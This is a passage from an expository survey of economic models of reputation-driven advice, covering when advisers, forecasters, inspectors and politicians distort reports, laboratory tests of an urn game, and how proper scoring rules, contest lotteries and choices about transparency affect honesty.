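The argument also depends on the bias having a known direction. If a bad adviser wanted the opposite of what the official wants, telling the truth would never look suspicious. If the official feared biases for and against the subsidy equally, good advisers could again be honest, though with more than two possible reports they would tend to choose ones closer to the middle. A good adviser who dislikes lying for its own sake is also more likely to stay honest. In Morris's model, the official cannot commit to paying for accurate advice, though he generally would if he could.

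### Does a long record clear her?

One correct recommendation does little for an honest adviser, but a record of many rounds might do more. As an illustration, suppose both kinds of adviser keep behaving as they do in the table. An honest adviser opposes the subsidy in half of all rounds, and each time the odds that she is good double. She recommends it and is right in three rounds out of eight, which multiplies the odds by 6/7, and recommends it and is wrong in one out of eight, which multiplies them by 0.4. The logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.174 a round on average, so odds that began even reach roughly 20 to 1 after about 17 checked rounds.

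A long record separates honest advisers from biased ones, but not in every case. After 17 rounds, about 9 percent of honest advisers would be trusted less than when they began. If an adviser's evidence happens to favour the subsidy four times in a row, and the adviser is right each time, the estimated probability that the adviser is honest still falls from 50 percent to 35 percent.

Advisers would also change their behaviour. An adviser who opposed every subsidy regardless of her evidence would pass odds of 20 to 1 after only five rounds, so good advisers would be tempted to do the same. Morris finds that bad advisers lie most when their reputation is very low or very high, because one more report then changes it little. In between, they are more honest to build their reputation.

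In an appendix he lets the relationship go on for ever and asks whether patience keeps the good adviser honest. Suppose she is almost perfectly patient, while bad advisers are so impatient that they always recommend the subsidy. Advising against it even once then proves an adviser is good. The official starts out nearly certain that she is bad, and her first signal favours the subsidy. If she reports it truthfully, the official ignores her, and his estimate of the chance that the subsidy is right stays near one half. If she lies and advises against the subsidy, she misleads him once but has his full trust from then on.

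Honesty would have won her that trust anyway, the first time her evidence was unfavourable. The lie therefore helps only in later rounds where her evidence has always been favourable up to and including that round. The chance of this is one half in the next round, a quarter in the one after, and so on, so she can expect one such round in total. She therefore weighs what the official loses now by being misled, when he could have stayed at even odds, against what he gains in one later round by trusting good evidence.

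For some utility functions the gain exceeds the loss and a patient adviser lies, so patience does not guarantee honesty. With squared error, the loss is three times the gain no matter how accurate the signal is, so this particular temptation disappears. In a version where questions differ in importance, Morris also finds that advice on sufficiently unimportant questions is still worthless.

How far ahead the audience looks may also matter. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a case where a long-lived player's wish to look good now destroys all the value of the relationship. They also show that the parties can avoid such losses if they all have long-run objectives.

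### Facts that advisers can prove but prefer to hide

The exception for provable evidence has a gap. An adviser may be able to prove what she found, but the audience often cannot tell whether she found anything. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) models a researcher who can reveal or withhold a fact she has but cannot invent one. Unbiased researchers share the decision maker's aims and biased ones do not, but both want to look unbiased.

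Suppose, for illustration, that half of all researchers are unbiased. Of these, 20 percent have evidence on some question, compared with 40 percent of biased researchers, who have looked harder for it. If everyone with evidence disclosed it, a researcher who did so would have a one in three chance of being unbiased, and one who reported nothing would have a 57 percent chance. A researcher who cares enough about that difference keeps quiet. In one of Orzach's examples, the evidence stays hidden even though both kinds of researcher and the decision maker would prefer the decision it supports. A later check would add nothing here, since the evidence is beyond dispute once someone shows it.

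The incentive reverses if unbiased researchers are more likely to have evidence. Silence then suggests bias, so researchers who care enough about their reputation disclose everything they have.

Orzach cites the economist Roland Fryer, who alleges that Harvard colleagues warned him against publishing data that showed no racial disparities in police use of high-level force. He also cites surveys in which nearly two-thirds of psychology professors said researchers could not mention some empirically supported conclusions without being punished. These reports fit the model, but they do not establish that the professors' only motive was to protect a reputation for impartiality.

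One proposed remedy is to have researchers commit to a disclosure policy before they see the data. The audience then judges the policy as well as the finding, and can assume that anyone who refuses to publish everything is biased. If researchers care enough about their reputations, they all promise full disclosure and the decision maker gets all the evidence. About a third of economists who run randomised trials already file plans in advance, but a plan binds them only if a journal or sponsor can require them to report every result it lists and no others. If researchers care little about their reputations, commitment can backfire, because a biased researcher can use it to choose a more effective selection of facts.

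### Doubts about both ability and motive

Checking advice against outcomes can become somewhat more effective if the audience also doubts the adviser's competence. In *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2019), a politician decides after one round whether to keep an adviser who may be unskilled, biased or both. Even a biased adviser reports honestly if she cares enough about her career, because a wrong recommendation makes her look unskilled and she loses the job.

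When biased and unbiased advisers say the same things, the politician learns about an adviser's skill but nothing about her integrity. A politician who cares mostly about later decisions may therefore be better off if biased advisers lie a little now, make more mistakes and lose their jobs. Pavesi and Scotti find that the politician benefits only if biased advisers lie more than unbiased ones.

A check can also make matters worse. *The Perverse Incentive of Knowing the Truth* (Garcia-Martinez, 2013) studies experts who act on a principal's behalf. A good expert has perfect information and always follows it. A biased expert always takes the same action. An ordinary expert has an imperfect signal and cares equally about looking like a good expert and not looking like a biased one.

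Suppose 30 percent of experts are good, 5 percent are biased and 65 percent are ordinary, and ordinary experts' signals are right 55 percent of the time. An ordinary expert whose signal points to the biased expert's action goes against it about 38 percent of the time when there is almost no chance of a check, and always when a check is certain. If he took that action, it would prove wrong 45 percent of the time, and the principal would then know that he was not good and think it more likely that he was biased. The other action at least clears him of bias, and it may turn out right by luck.

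The result holds only when the signal is weak and the probability of bias is neither very low nor very high. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for it in *Reputation and perverse transparency under two concerns* (2023). The result differs from Pavesi and Scotti's largely because their biased adviser can choose to be honest to save her career. The biased expert in this model never changes his behaviour, so his preferred action stays suspect however closely the principal checks.

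Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, find that asking advisers to declare their interests can weaken their incentive to follow the evidence. The panel members they study sign their reports, have interests that an auditor can confirm, and want to look competent once the truth is known. If readers know that a member has ties to a drug's sponsor, they give her favourable report less weight, but they also excuse it if it proves wrong, because they expected it whatever her ability.

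Instead of naming each member's interests, a panel can publish nothing about them, or publish only how many members lean each way. In a large panel where nearly everyone follows their interests, the reputational reward for going against one's own interest is four times as large under secrecy as under naming, and five times as large when only the count is published. For any given pattern of reporting, readers also learn as much about the drug from the count as they would from the names. Publishing the count works only if outsiders cannot already guess who has which interest.

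### Advisers who say the suspect thing on purpose

In Morris's model, a good adviser who risks her standing by recommending the subsidy is sincere, because she has nothing to gain from a false recommendation. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) describes an exception. Its model adds a third round and a third kind of adviser, who always tells the truth, and gives every adviser perfect information. The audience still learns the truth after each round.

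Suppose the subsidy is wasteful. Bad advisers have a strong reason to say so, because it makes them look truthful. If enough of them do, a good adviser can distinguish herself from them by recommending the subsidy, even though everyone will soon know that her advice was false. The audience ignores her in the second round, but by the third it is more confident that she shares its aims.

This cannot happen with two rounds. Chen and Ishida prove that it can happen with three when truthful advisers are common, the third decision matters a great deal, and the possible benefit of the right decision in one of the two states has no upper limit. These conditions are demanding, and the proof shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

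## Reputation for accuracy compared with payment by score

An unbiased adviser may hide what she saw even when her advice is sure to be checked against the outcome. When readers were sure to learn whether the governor took a bribe, the newspaper reported honestly because its evidence was strong enough to change its editors' best guess. Much of what advisers know is weaker evidence, which may make an unlikely outcome a serious possibility but not the most likely one. An adviser who wants to look well informed then has little reason to mention it.

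### An orange ball

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) reduces the problem to a game with coloured balls. Each ball has an outer shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The adviser sees the shell and reports a colour to an evaluator, who represents the audience. The evaluator then sees the core and estimates the chance that the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always match, rather than an uninformative one, where half the shells are orange regardless of core colour. The two urns are equally likely, and neither player knows which one supplied the ball. The adviser's pay rises with the evaluator's estimate, which serves as her reputation.

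Suppose 80 percent of the cores in each urn are blue. Of 1,000 balls from the informative urn, 200 have orange shells, all with orange cores. Of 1,000 balls from the uninformative urn, 500 have orange shells, and 400 of those have blue cores. An adviser who sees an orange shell should therefore think the core is blue with probability 400/700, or 57 percent.

If the evaluator trusts her, a report that matches the core raises her standing from one half to two thirds, because a match is twice as likely with the informative urn. A mismatch lowers it to zero. She says blue because that gives her an expected standing of 0.38, compared with 0.29 for telling the truth.

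When 60 percent of cores are blue, a core with an orange shell has only a 33 percent chance of being blue. Her expected standing is then 0.22 if she says blue and 0.44 if she tells the truth.

Across both urns, the shell matches the core 75 percent of the time. Honesty is the best reply to a trusting evaluator as long as the prior for blue is below 75 percent. The newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model always satisfy the same condition, so the two models agree.

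With the stronger prior, an evaluator who understands the adviser's incentives expects her to say blue every time, so he learns nothing when she does. He would have learned from honest reports whether the chance of an orange core was 43 percent or 8 percent, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure against orange.

Even with the milder prior, honesty is the adviser's better choice only if the evaluator thinks the chance that she is truthful is above 57 percent. If he expects her to say blue whatever she sees, a blue report leaves her reputation at 0.50, which is better than the 0.44 she can expect from an honest report of orange. Both honesty and constant blue are equilibria, and the check does not determine which one the players reach.

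### When evidence comes in degrees

An adviser who can report only one of two colours must either tell the truth or lie outright. If her evidence can take any value, she can also shade her report slightly, which makes honesty harder to sustain. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) prove in *Reputational cheap talk* that full honesty is then an equilibrium only in special cases, even though the audience always learns the outcome.

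An adviser who wants a reputation for accuracy can have a reason to misreport, because the audience uses her report to work out what she saw and then compares that with the outcome. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 percent. A forecaster has private evidence pointing to 4 percent and gives it the same weight as the common view, so her honest forecast is 3 percent. If the market takes that forecast as honest, it infers that her evidence pointed to 4 percent. But she expects growth of about 3 percent, so her evidence will probably look a point too high. She would rather have the market believe that her evidence pointed to 3 percent, which she can achieve by forecasting 2.5 percent.

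A rational market allows for the shading, but in equilibrium it can never recover her exact evidence, because if it could, she would shade again. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes an equilibrium in which the forecaster can still reveal some information, but only whether her evidence lies above or below the common view. If the common view and her evidence each have a standard error of one point, the market treats her two possible reports as forecasts of about 2.6 and 1.4 percent. These forecasts are unbiased but vague, and they achieve about 64 percent of the reduction in average squared error that full honesty would bring.

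*Professional advice* (2006) analyses a version of the model in which no more than two distinct messages can get through. The adviser can convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength, and if the audience already leans towards one answer, she may convey nothing. Strong evidence that proves right is a better sign of ability than weak evidence that proves right, so when one answer is clearly more likely, every adviser wants to claim strong evidence for it. With two possible answers, no adviser is believable once the audience is more than two thirds sure of one of them, however good her reputation. An adviser whose expected ability is halfway up the scale loses her credibility when the audience is only about 51 percent sure.

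The limit of two messages depends on the type of evidence assumed, and Ottaviani and Sørensen construct another type that allows three. The loss of information is more general and persists even if the adviser also cares about the quality of the decision, as long as she gives enough weight to her reputation. When advisers speak in turn, they eventually herd, and learning stops short of certainty.

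Advisers still report honestly in two special cases. In the first, nobody has any prior idea of the answer, so an adviser has no common view to shift her report towards. In the second, the answer could be any number and the adviser's evidence is either exactly right or pure noise, so any number other than the one she saw would almost certainly be wrong.

An adviser who knows her own ability has another reason to exaggerate, because able advisers hold more extreme beliefs. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite earlier work which found that older economic forecasters depart further from the consensus. This may be because experience has taught the forecasters how good they are, though other explanations are possible.

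### The urn game in the laboratory

Meloso and colleagues ran their game with 94 participants at Bocconi University. Each participant played 64 periods, either as an adviser throughout or as an evaluator throughout, with a randomly chosen partner each time. The share of blue cores was 60 percent in half the periods and 80 percent in the others. Before seeing a ball, the adviser chose either to report the shell truthfully or to say blue whatever its colour, so she could not call a blue shell orange.

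The main results come from each participant's second block of 16 periods with a given prior. Advisers chose the truthful plan 37 percent of the time under the strong prior and 49 percent under the mild one. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts. But advisers misreported about half the time even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. With experience, their truthfulness fell by about seven percentage points under the strong prior and did not change significantly under the mild one.

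These averages combine several types of adviser. About 41 percent misreported most of the time under both priors, while 30 percent were mostly truthful under both. Meloso and colleagues attribute this truthfulness to a dislike of lying. Only 15 percent told the truth under the mild prior and misreported under the strong one, as an adviser facing a trusting evaluator should.

The evaluators earned more when their estimates were more accurate. The table shows their average estimate of the chance that the urn was informative. It also shows, beside each average, the estimate that Bayes' rule would give to someone who knew how often advisers told the truth.

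| Report | Core | Average estimate, mild prior | Bayes' rule, mild prior | Average estimate, strong prior | Bayes' rule, strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Blue | Orange | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| Orange | Blue | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Orange | Orange | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |

Evaluators put the four cases in the right order, but under the strong prior they punished a wrong report of blue far too heavily. They should have allowed for the many advisers who said blue whatever they saw, which makes the report uninformative about the urn. Meloso and colleagues find that evaluators treated accurate reports as a sign of honesty and inaccurate ones as a sign of lying. Under the strong prior, an adviser who always says blue is right 80 percent of the time, so judging her by accuracy makes her look honest.

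Under the strong prior, the evaluators' mistake weakened the incentive to misreport. An adviser who saw orange could expect about 10 more points of standing from saying blue than from telling the truth, compared with about 22 if the evaluator had applied Bayes' rule correctly. Under the mild prior, telling the truth earned about two points more than misreporting, so the choice made little difference to an adviser's standing.

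To separate the advisers' behaviour from the evaluators' mistakes, the experimenters recruited new advisers to play against computers. Forty-seven of them could count on being believed, because their program always treated their advice as truthful and applied Bayes' rule. Under the mild prior, where honesty was the better strategy, the truthful share rose by 17 percentage points to about 66 percent. Under the strong prior, where it was not, the share was about 34 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the result with human evaluators.

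Another 48 participants faced a program that started with no firm estimate of advisers' honesty and updated it from experience. Under both priors, they behaved like participants who faced human evaluators. In the first 16 periods with the mild prior, they misreported 46 percent of the time, so the program's estimate of their honesty stayed low, which kept the reward for honesty small.

### Paying for a stated probability

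In the urn game, the adviser must name a colour, and the evaluator judges her by what her report reveals about her information. Meteorologists in the 1950s developed a method that avoids both problems, in which the adviser states a probability and her pay depends on a formula that her employer fixes in advance. The formula is a strictly proper scoring rule if stating her true belief gives her a better expected score than stating anything else.

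Let p be the adviser's belief that the core is orange and y the probability she states. Let x be 1 if the core turns out orange and 0 if it turns out blue. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, charges her the squared error (y − x)². Her expected loss is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)²

She cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero if she states her true belief and positive otherwise, so honesty is optimal.

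The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Its expected value is

p ln y + (1 − p) ln(1 − y)

and its slope in y is p/y − (1 − p)/(1 − y). The slope is positive when y is below p and negative when y is above it, so the score is highest when y equals p.

When 80 percent of cores are blue, an adviser who sees an orange shell believes there is a 43 percent chance that the core is orange. If she states that figure, her expected Brier loss is 0.245. If she states zero, which corresponds to saying blue, her expected loss is 0.429. Under the logarithmic score, stating zero would give her a 43 percent chance of an infinite penalty.

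Allowing the adviser to state a probability would not be enough without the payment rule. An honest adviser would only ever state two figures in this game, 43 percent after an orange shell and 8 percent after a blue one, so an evaluator who hears 43 knows that she saw orange. If he then judges her by whether the core was orange, her expected standing after an orange shell is still 0.29 if she truthfully states 43 percent and 0.38 if she states 8 percent. Under the Brier score, that lie raises her expected loss by 0.124, because the score depends only on the stated number and the outcome, not on what the number reveals about the shell.

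The employer must therefore commit to the formula before the adviser speaks. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters report honestly if the market commits to judging them by the size of their errors. Without that commitment, a rational market will later use all the available information to judge their ability, which again gives them a reason to distort their forecasts.

They also describe a contract that pays for the report itself. In the urn game, the evaluator could give the adviser a bonus for saying orange, whatever the core turned out to be. The bonus would have to be worth at least 0.10 of standing, the amount she loses by telling the truth, but less than 0.56, or advisers who saw blue would say orange too. To set this bonus, the evaluator needs detailed knowledge of the adviser's evidence and of how much she values her reputation. A scoring rule requires no knowledge of her evidence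 and, if she cares only about pay, none of her reputation either.

The choice between scores depends partly on how serious the employer considers errors about rare events. Suppose an adviser says 0.1 percent when the true chance is 1 percent. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is the same as for saying 49.1 percent when the true chance is 50. Under the logarithmic score, it is nearly 90 times as large. The Brier score can also produce odd rankings when there are more than two outcomes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares two forecasts for a football match that Brazil wins. One gives 50 percent to a win, 30 to a draw and 20 to a loss, while the other gives 55, 45 and zero. The first gets the better Brier score, although the second gave the actual result a higher probability. The logarithmic score ranks the second forecast higher.

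Pay must also rise in proportion to the score. MacKay points out that a bonus for passing a threshold generally destroys the incentive for honesty. Suppose the adviser in the urn game earns a bonus whenever her Brier loss is below 0.1. If she honestly forecasts 43 percent, her loss will be 0.18 or 0.33, so she can never earn the bonus. By forecasting 30 percent instead, she would earn it whenever the core is blue.

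### Prizes for the best forecaster

Organisations often prefer to give one large prize, which attracts publicity and costs less to administer than many small payments. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how a single prize distorts forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80 percent chance and knows that her only rival will say 90. If she reports 80, she gets the better Brier score only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she reports 95, she wins if the event happens, which by her own estimate raises her chance of the prize to 80 percent.

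Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Exaggeration is not always the best strategy, though. When MacKay was leading his department's World Cup tournament with a few games left, he switched to more cautious probabilities to protect his position.

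Contests and reputation can push forecasts in opposite directions. The growth forecaster whose honest forecast was 3 percent would lower it to 2.5 for a market that assumed she was reporting honestly. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium for a large winner-takes-all contest, she would forecast about 3.2. Going slightly above her best guess hardly reduces her chance of being right, and because most forecasts cluster near 2, she would share the prize with fewer rivals if she won. Readers who understand the contest can in principle correct for this exaggeration and recover her evidence, but concern for reputation produces vague forecasts from which some of the evidence can't be recovered.

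A contest may also fail to identify the best forecaster. When many people forecast a limited number of events, luck decides much of the ranking. In simulations in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019), the winner of a large tournament was less likely to be one of the few most accurate entrants than intuition suggests. Public forecasting platforms have also had problems with their rewards. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) reported that the scoring rule at Good Judgment Open was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments gave forecasters reasons to distort their probabilities and withhold information from one another.

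An organiser who can commit to any rule can avoid the distortion by paying everyone in proportion to a proper score. If there must be a single prize, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can make honesty strictly optimal. They propose a lottery in which a better score raises the chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between her score and her rival's. The forecaster who believes 80 percent and faces a rival at 90 then expects a 50.5 percent chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4 percent if she says 95.

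With a single event, this lottery picks the winner almost at random. With many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to the forecaster who wins most often. The chance that the most accurate forecaster gets the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they do not treat information about one event as evidence about another.

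### A stake in the decision

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the payment is all the adviser wants from her forecast. Suppose she earns €100 minus €100 times her Brier loss, and her client will bet on orange if she puts its chance at 50 percent or more. She believes it is 43 percent. Saying 50 would cost her only about 50 cents on average, because the expected penalty is proportional to the square of the misstatement, which is small. If she gains more than that when the client bets, she will say 50.

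If her gain instead rises by b euros for each unit of probability she states, and the score is worth k euros per unit, she overstates her belief by b/(2k). Doubling k halves the overstatement but never eliminates it.

If the client knows the adviser's stake, he can cancel it by deducting b times her stated probability from her fee, and the scoring rule then works as before. In Morris's model, the client does not know whether the adviser has a stake, so committing to pay by score can only reduce the distortion. He could raise the reward for accuracy until the remaining distortion was small, but that might be expensive, and a deduction meant for a biased adviser would push an honest adviser's reports in the opposite direction.

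### Future work

An adviser who is paid by score may also want people to consult her later. In the urn game with the strong prior, falsely stating 8 percent after seeing an orange shell raises her expected standing by 0.095 and her expected Brier loss by 0.124. If a perfect reputation would be worth €1,000 to her in later work, her fee must fall by at least €770 per unit of Brier loss to make her choose the honest figure over 8 percent.

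The employer could avoid this expense by committing to a rule for future influence as well, but an apparently reasonable rule can make matters worse. Ottaviani and Sørensen recall work by the statisticians Bayarri and DeGroot on a panel whose members gain weight in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, members who want influence misreport their beliefs. Suppose a member with little weight believes orange has a 43 percent chance, while the rest of the panel says 20 percent. An honest forecast would multiply her weight by about 1.3 on average, but a forecast of 100 percent would multiply it by about 2.1. She risks losing all her influence, but the gamble is worthwhile because she had little to begin with.

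Forecasters have less reason to misreport their beliefs when their influence changes gradually with their scores. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) analyses a rule that adjusts forecasters' weights in small steps according to their scores, then uses the weights to choose a winner at random. Under this rule, forecasters' reports stay close to their true beliefs, and the number of events needed to find a nearly best forecaster is within a constant factor of the number needed if everyone were honest.

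An employer who controls all of the adviser's future rewards can therefore keep her honest, or nearly so. But other employers, who are not bound by her contract, may also read her forecasts and judge her ability, and she will still care what they think. An employer can limit their influence by keeping her name off the forecast. The Survey of Professional Forecasters does not disclose who made each prediction, so that economists can say what they expect without fearing the consequences of an error.

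## Advice that affects what can be checked

The case for checking assumes that advice does not affect whether the audience observes the outcome. This is true of economic forecasts, because statisticians will publish next year's growth figure whatever economists predict, but it is untrue of much practical advice. An analyst can avoid being checked by persuading investors not to fund a start-up, since nobody will then learn whether it would have succeeded. It also matters whether the audience sees only how a decision turned out or also what the decision was.

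### Watching the decision and watching the result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) distinguishes information about an expert's action from information about its consequence. The 2004 draft describes a fund manager who chooses between blue chips (shares of large, established companies) and shares of smaller high-tech firms. Able managers can tell when high-tech shares will do better, but in years when blue chips do better, their evidence is no better than a coin toss. Ordinary managers are always guessing. The manager does not know whether he is able or ordinary.

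The table shows what 800 managers would do if half of them were able, all of them followed their evidence, and each kind of year were equally likely.

| Portfolio chosen | Shares that did better | Able managers | Ordinary managers | Chance that the manager is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech | High-tech | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| High-tech | Blue chips | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Blue chips | High-tech | 0 | 100 | 0% |
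| Blue chips | Blue chips | 100 | 100 | 50% |

An investor who sees the portfolio thinks at least as well of a manager who chose high-tech shares as of one who chose blue chips, whichever do better. When a manager's evidence favours blue chips, it has a two in three chance of being right, yet his expected standing is 33 percent if he buys them and 56 percent if he buys high-tech shares. So it cannot be an equilibrium for managers to follow their evidence. They all buy the same portfolio whatever their evidence, so the investor gets the better portfolio half the time and learns nothing about which managers are able.

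Now suppose the investor sees only whether the manager chose the better portfolio. Success raises the probability she assigns to his being able to 60 percent, and failure lowers it to 33 percent. (Prat's text gives 40 percent for failure, but his assumptions imply 33.) The manager can look able only by being right, so he follows his evidence and succeeds 62.5 percent of the time. The investor gets better decisions now and also learns something about the manager.

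Watching the portfolio does harm here because one kind of evidence indicates ability much more strongly than the other. If able managers were also right at least 75 percent of the time in blue-chip years, they would follow their evidence even when watched, and the investor should look. Prat points out that once the manager has chosen, the investor always learns something by looking, and she learns most in the cases where she should have promised not to look.

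Seeing the manager's decision and seeing its result complement each other, because a manager who makes a choice just to look impressive will probably get a poor result. In the example, if the investor always learns the result, the manager stays honest as long as the investor has at most a 29 percent chance of seeing the portfolio. If the investor learns the result only half the time, that limit falls to about 15 percent. Prat therefore expects governments to reveal decisions only once people can judge the results. Sweden, for instance, releases the working papers behind a public decision only after the government has implemented it.

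He also sees a possible link with Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny's (1992) finding that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds did. Professionals watch pension funds closely and hear managers explain their strategies, while most mutual fund investors look only at yearly returns. The pattern fits the model, though the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

Concealing the action is harder when the action is advice, since a client has to hear a recommendation to use it. Concealment can still work if someone other than the client judges the adviser. A bank could let its traders read an analyst's recommendations and show her superiors only how much money those recommendations made.

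### When the likelier outcome is not the one to prepare for

Prat concluded that information about consequences always helps the audience, but his model treats every error as equally harmful. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, show that the conclusion can fail when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. A check encourages the expert to choose whatever is most likely to prove correct, which may be the wrong choice when it risks an unlikely but very harmful outcome.

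In an invented example, an inspector must admit or destroy suspect shipments of plants. Out of 1,000 shipments, 100 carry a destructive beetle. Destroying a clean shipment wastes €10,000. Admitting an infested one causes €200,000 of damage, which appears years later and nobody can trace to its source. Half of all inspectors are well informed and always choose correctly. The others have evidence that is right 80 percent of the time, so for every 1,000 shipments they receive 260 warnings, of which 80 are genuine.

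After a warning, the chance of infestation is only 31 percent, so the shipment is still probably clean. But the inspector should destroy it, because admitting it would cost €62,000 on average and destroying it would cost only €7,000. An ordinary inspector who acted on every warning would lose €5.8 million over the 1,000 shipments.

Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from every shipment and publishes the result. If ordinary inspectors never destroy anything, an inspector who destroys a shipment that proves infested will certainly be judged well informed. But when an ordinary inspector receives a warning, the chance that the shipment is infested is only 31 percent. If she admits it, there is a 69 percent chance that it will prove clean, in which case observers will put the probability that she is well informed at 50 percent. Her expected reputation is therefore 35 percent if she admits the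 shipment and 31 percent if she destroys it. Every ordinary inspector therefore admits the shipment, and the losses come to €20 million.

Without the laboratory, ordinary inspectors have to destroy shipments as often as well-informed ones do, for the same reason as the unchecked newspapers discussed earlier. They destroy 100 of the 260 suspicious shipments, at a loss of about €14.5 million. The check has cost the public €5.5 million. It exposes ordinary inspectors only when a shipment turns out to be infested, which happens one time in ten.

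This harm differs from the one in Garcia-Martinez's model, where a check pushes an expert to act against his best guess to avoid looking biased. The inspector does act on her best guess, but it is a poor guide to action. The agency could avoid the problem by asking her for a probability and paying her by a proper scoring rule, because it could then weigh her 31 percent against the costs itself.

Fox and Van Weelden add that when the audience starts out confident enough of one state, it should never observe both the action and the consequence. If learning the consequence helps at all, it helps more when the action stays hidden.

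### Advice to do nothing

So far the audience has been equally likely to learn the outcome whichever decision it makes. Camara and Dupuis (2019) drop that assumption in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*. In their example, Sarah advises Jamal on whether to invest in Rajeev's start-up. If she advises against it and Rajeev gets no money, Jamal will never find out whether she was right. A referee who recommends rejecting a paper and a critic who persuades readers to skip a film are in a similar position.

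Suppose everyone gives the start-up a 40 percent chance of success, and Jamal will invest only if he thinks success is more likely than failure. Half of advisers are skilled and read such cases correctly 90 percent of the time, while the rest do so 60 percent of the time. Sarah does not know which kind of adviser she is. Her evidence is favourable, which raises the chance of success to 67 percent.

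If she recommends the investment, Jamal will see the result. Success would raise her standing from 50 percent to 60 and failure would lower it to 20, so she can expect 47 percent. If she advises against it, he won't learn how it would have turned out and has to judge her by what he already believes. Assuming she is honest, he now puts the chance of failure at 82 percent, so he thinks she is probably right, and her standing rises to 53 percent. She therefore hides her evidence and advises against investing. If Jamal were going to learn the outcome either way, the same lie would leave her with an expected standing of 33 percent.

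Jamal can work this out, so he stops listening, and a promising start-up goes unfunded. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry. When the audience can see that advice to invest was bad but not that advice to abstain was, an adviser can credibly recommend only options that the audience already gives at least a 50 percent chance of being good. If the outcome were always visible, Sarah could credibly recommend start-ups that initially had as little as a 25 percent chance of being good. The barrier affects newcomers, while experts can go on recommending the products of established firms.

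A better reputation can make the problem worse. Suppose the start-up could repay Jamal many times over, so he will invest unless the chance of success falls below 20 percent. If Sarah has an even chance of being skilled, her advice against investing would lower his estimate from 40 percent to 18, and he would stay out, leaving her advice unchecked. An adviser with only a one in four chance of being skilled would lower it to 24 percent. Jamal would invest anyway and see the outcome, so that adviser does best by telling the truth. Camara and Dupuis call it the guru effect when an adviser loses credibility because people would believe her too readily.

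A second adviser may restore Sarah's incentive to be honest. If Jamal also consults someone else who is honest and equally skilled, one favourable opinion and one unfavourable one leave his estimate at 40 percent, and he invests. Sarah's favourable evidence suggests that the other adviser's is probably favourable too, so her lie is less likely to hide the outcome. Her expected standing from lying drops to 39 percent, below the 47 percent she gets for honesty. But a second adviser can do harm where one alone could not have stopped the investment, because two unfavourable opinions together may stop it and so hide the outcome.

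Jamal could also fund some of the start-ups that Sarah rejects. In the version where he needs better than even odds, he would have to fund about 31 percent of them, chosen at random, to keep her honest. Suppose each investment gains or loses €1,000. Over 100 start-ups, her honest recommendations would earn him €15,000 on average, but funding 17 of the 55 she rejects would cost about €11,000. He would still make about €4,000, if he were willing to keep investing in companies with an 18 percent chance of success.

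Another remedy is to make an adviser's reputation matter less. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) describes a model by Aghion and Jackson in which a leader prefers a safe action because it reveals nothing about his ability. Tenure or severance pay can encourage leaders and advisers like this to take worthwhile risks. However, an employer who protects a good adviser from one visible failure also protects a bad one.

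### Politicians who defy opinion to be seen to be right

Unequal visibility does not always favour caution. In *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts model an incumbent who wants re-election and has private information about which policy is better. His choice depends on his competence, the quality of his challenger and the chance that voters will learn the result before they vote. He may pander by choosing a popular policy that he believes is wrong. He may also improve his chances by choosing an unpopular policy that serves the public, which Shotts calls "true leadership" in an account by Stanford GSB. Sometimes he even has an electoral reason to choose a policy that is both unpopular and bad.

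An invented example shows how visibility can produce that last result. Voters think the popular policy has a 60 percent chance of being right. They will see the effects of the unpopular policy before the election, but those of the popular policy only afterward. Of 1,000 incumbents, 400 are competent and choose correctly. The other 600 have evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. The challenger has a 48 percent chance of being competent, and voters keep an incumbent only if his chance is at least as high.

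If every incumbent followed his evidence, one who chose the popular policy would have a standing of 43 percent and lose. An ordinary incumbent whose evidence favours the popular policy would then do better to choose the unpopular one, which has a 31 percent chance of proving right and getting him re-elected. But if all such incumbents did this, only competent incumbents would choose the popular policy, and choosing it would win the election. In equilibrium, one in six of these ordinary incumbents chooses the unpopular policy, even though he thinks the popular one is probably right. Voters are then indifferent between the challenger and an incumbent who chose the popular policy, and they re-elect that incumbent 31 percent of the time.

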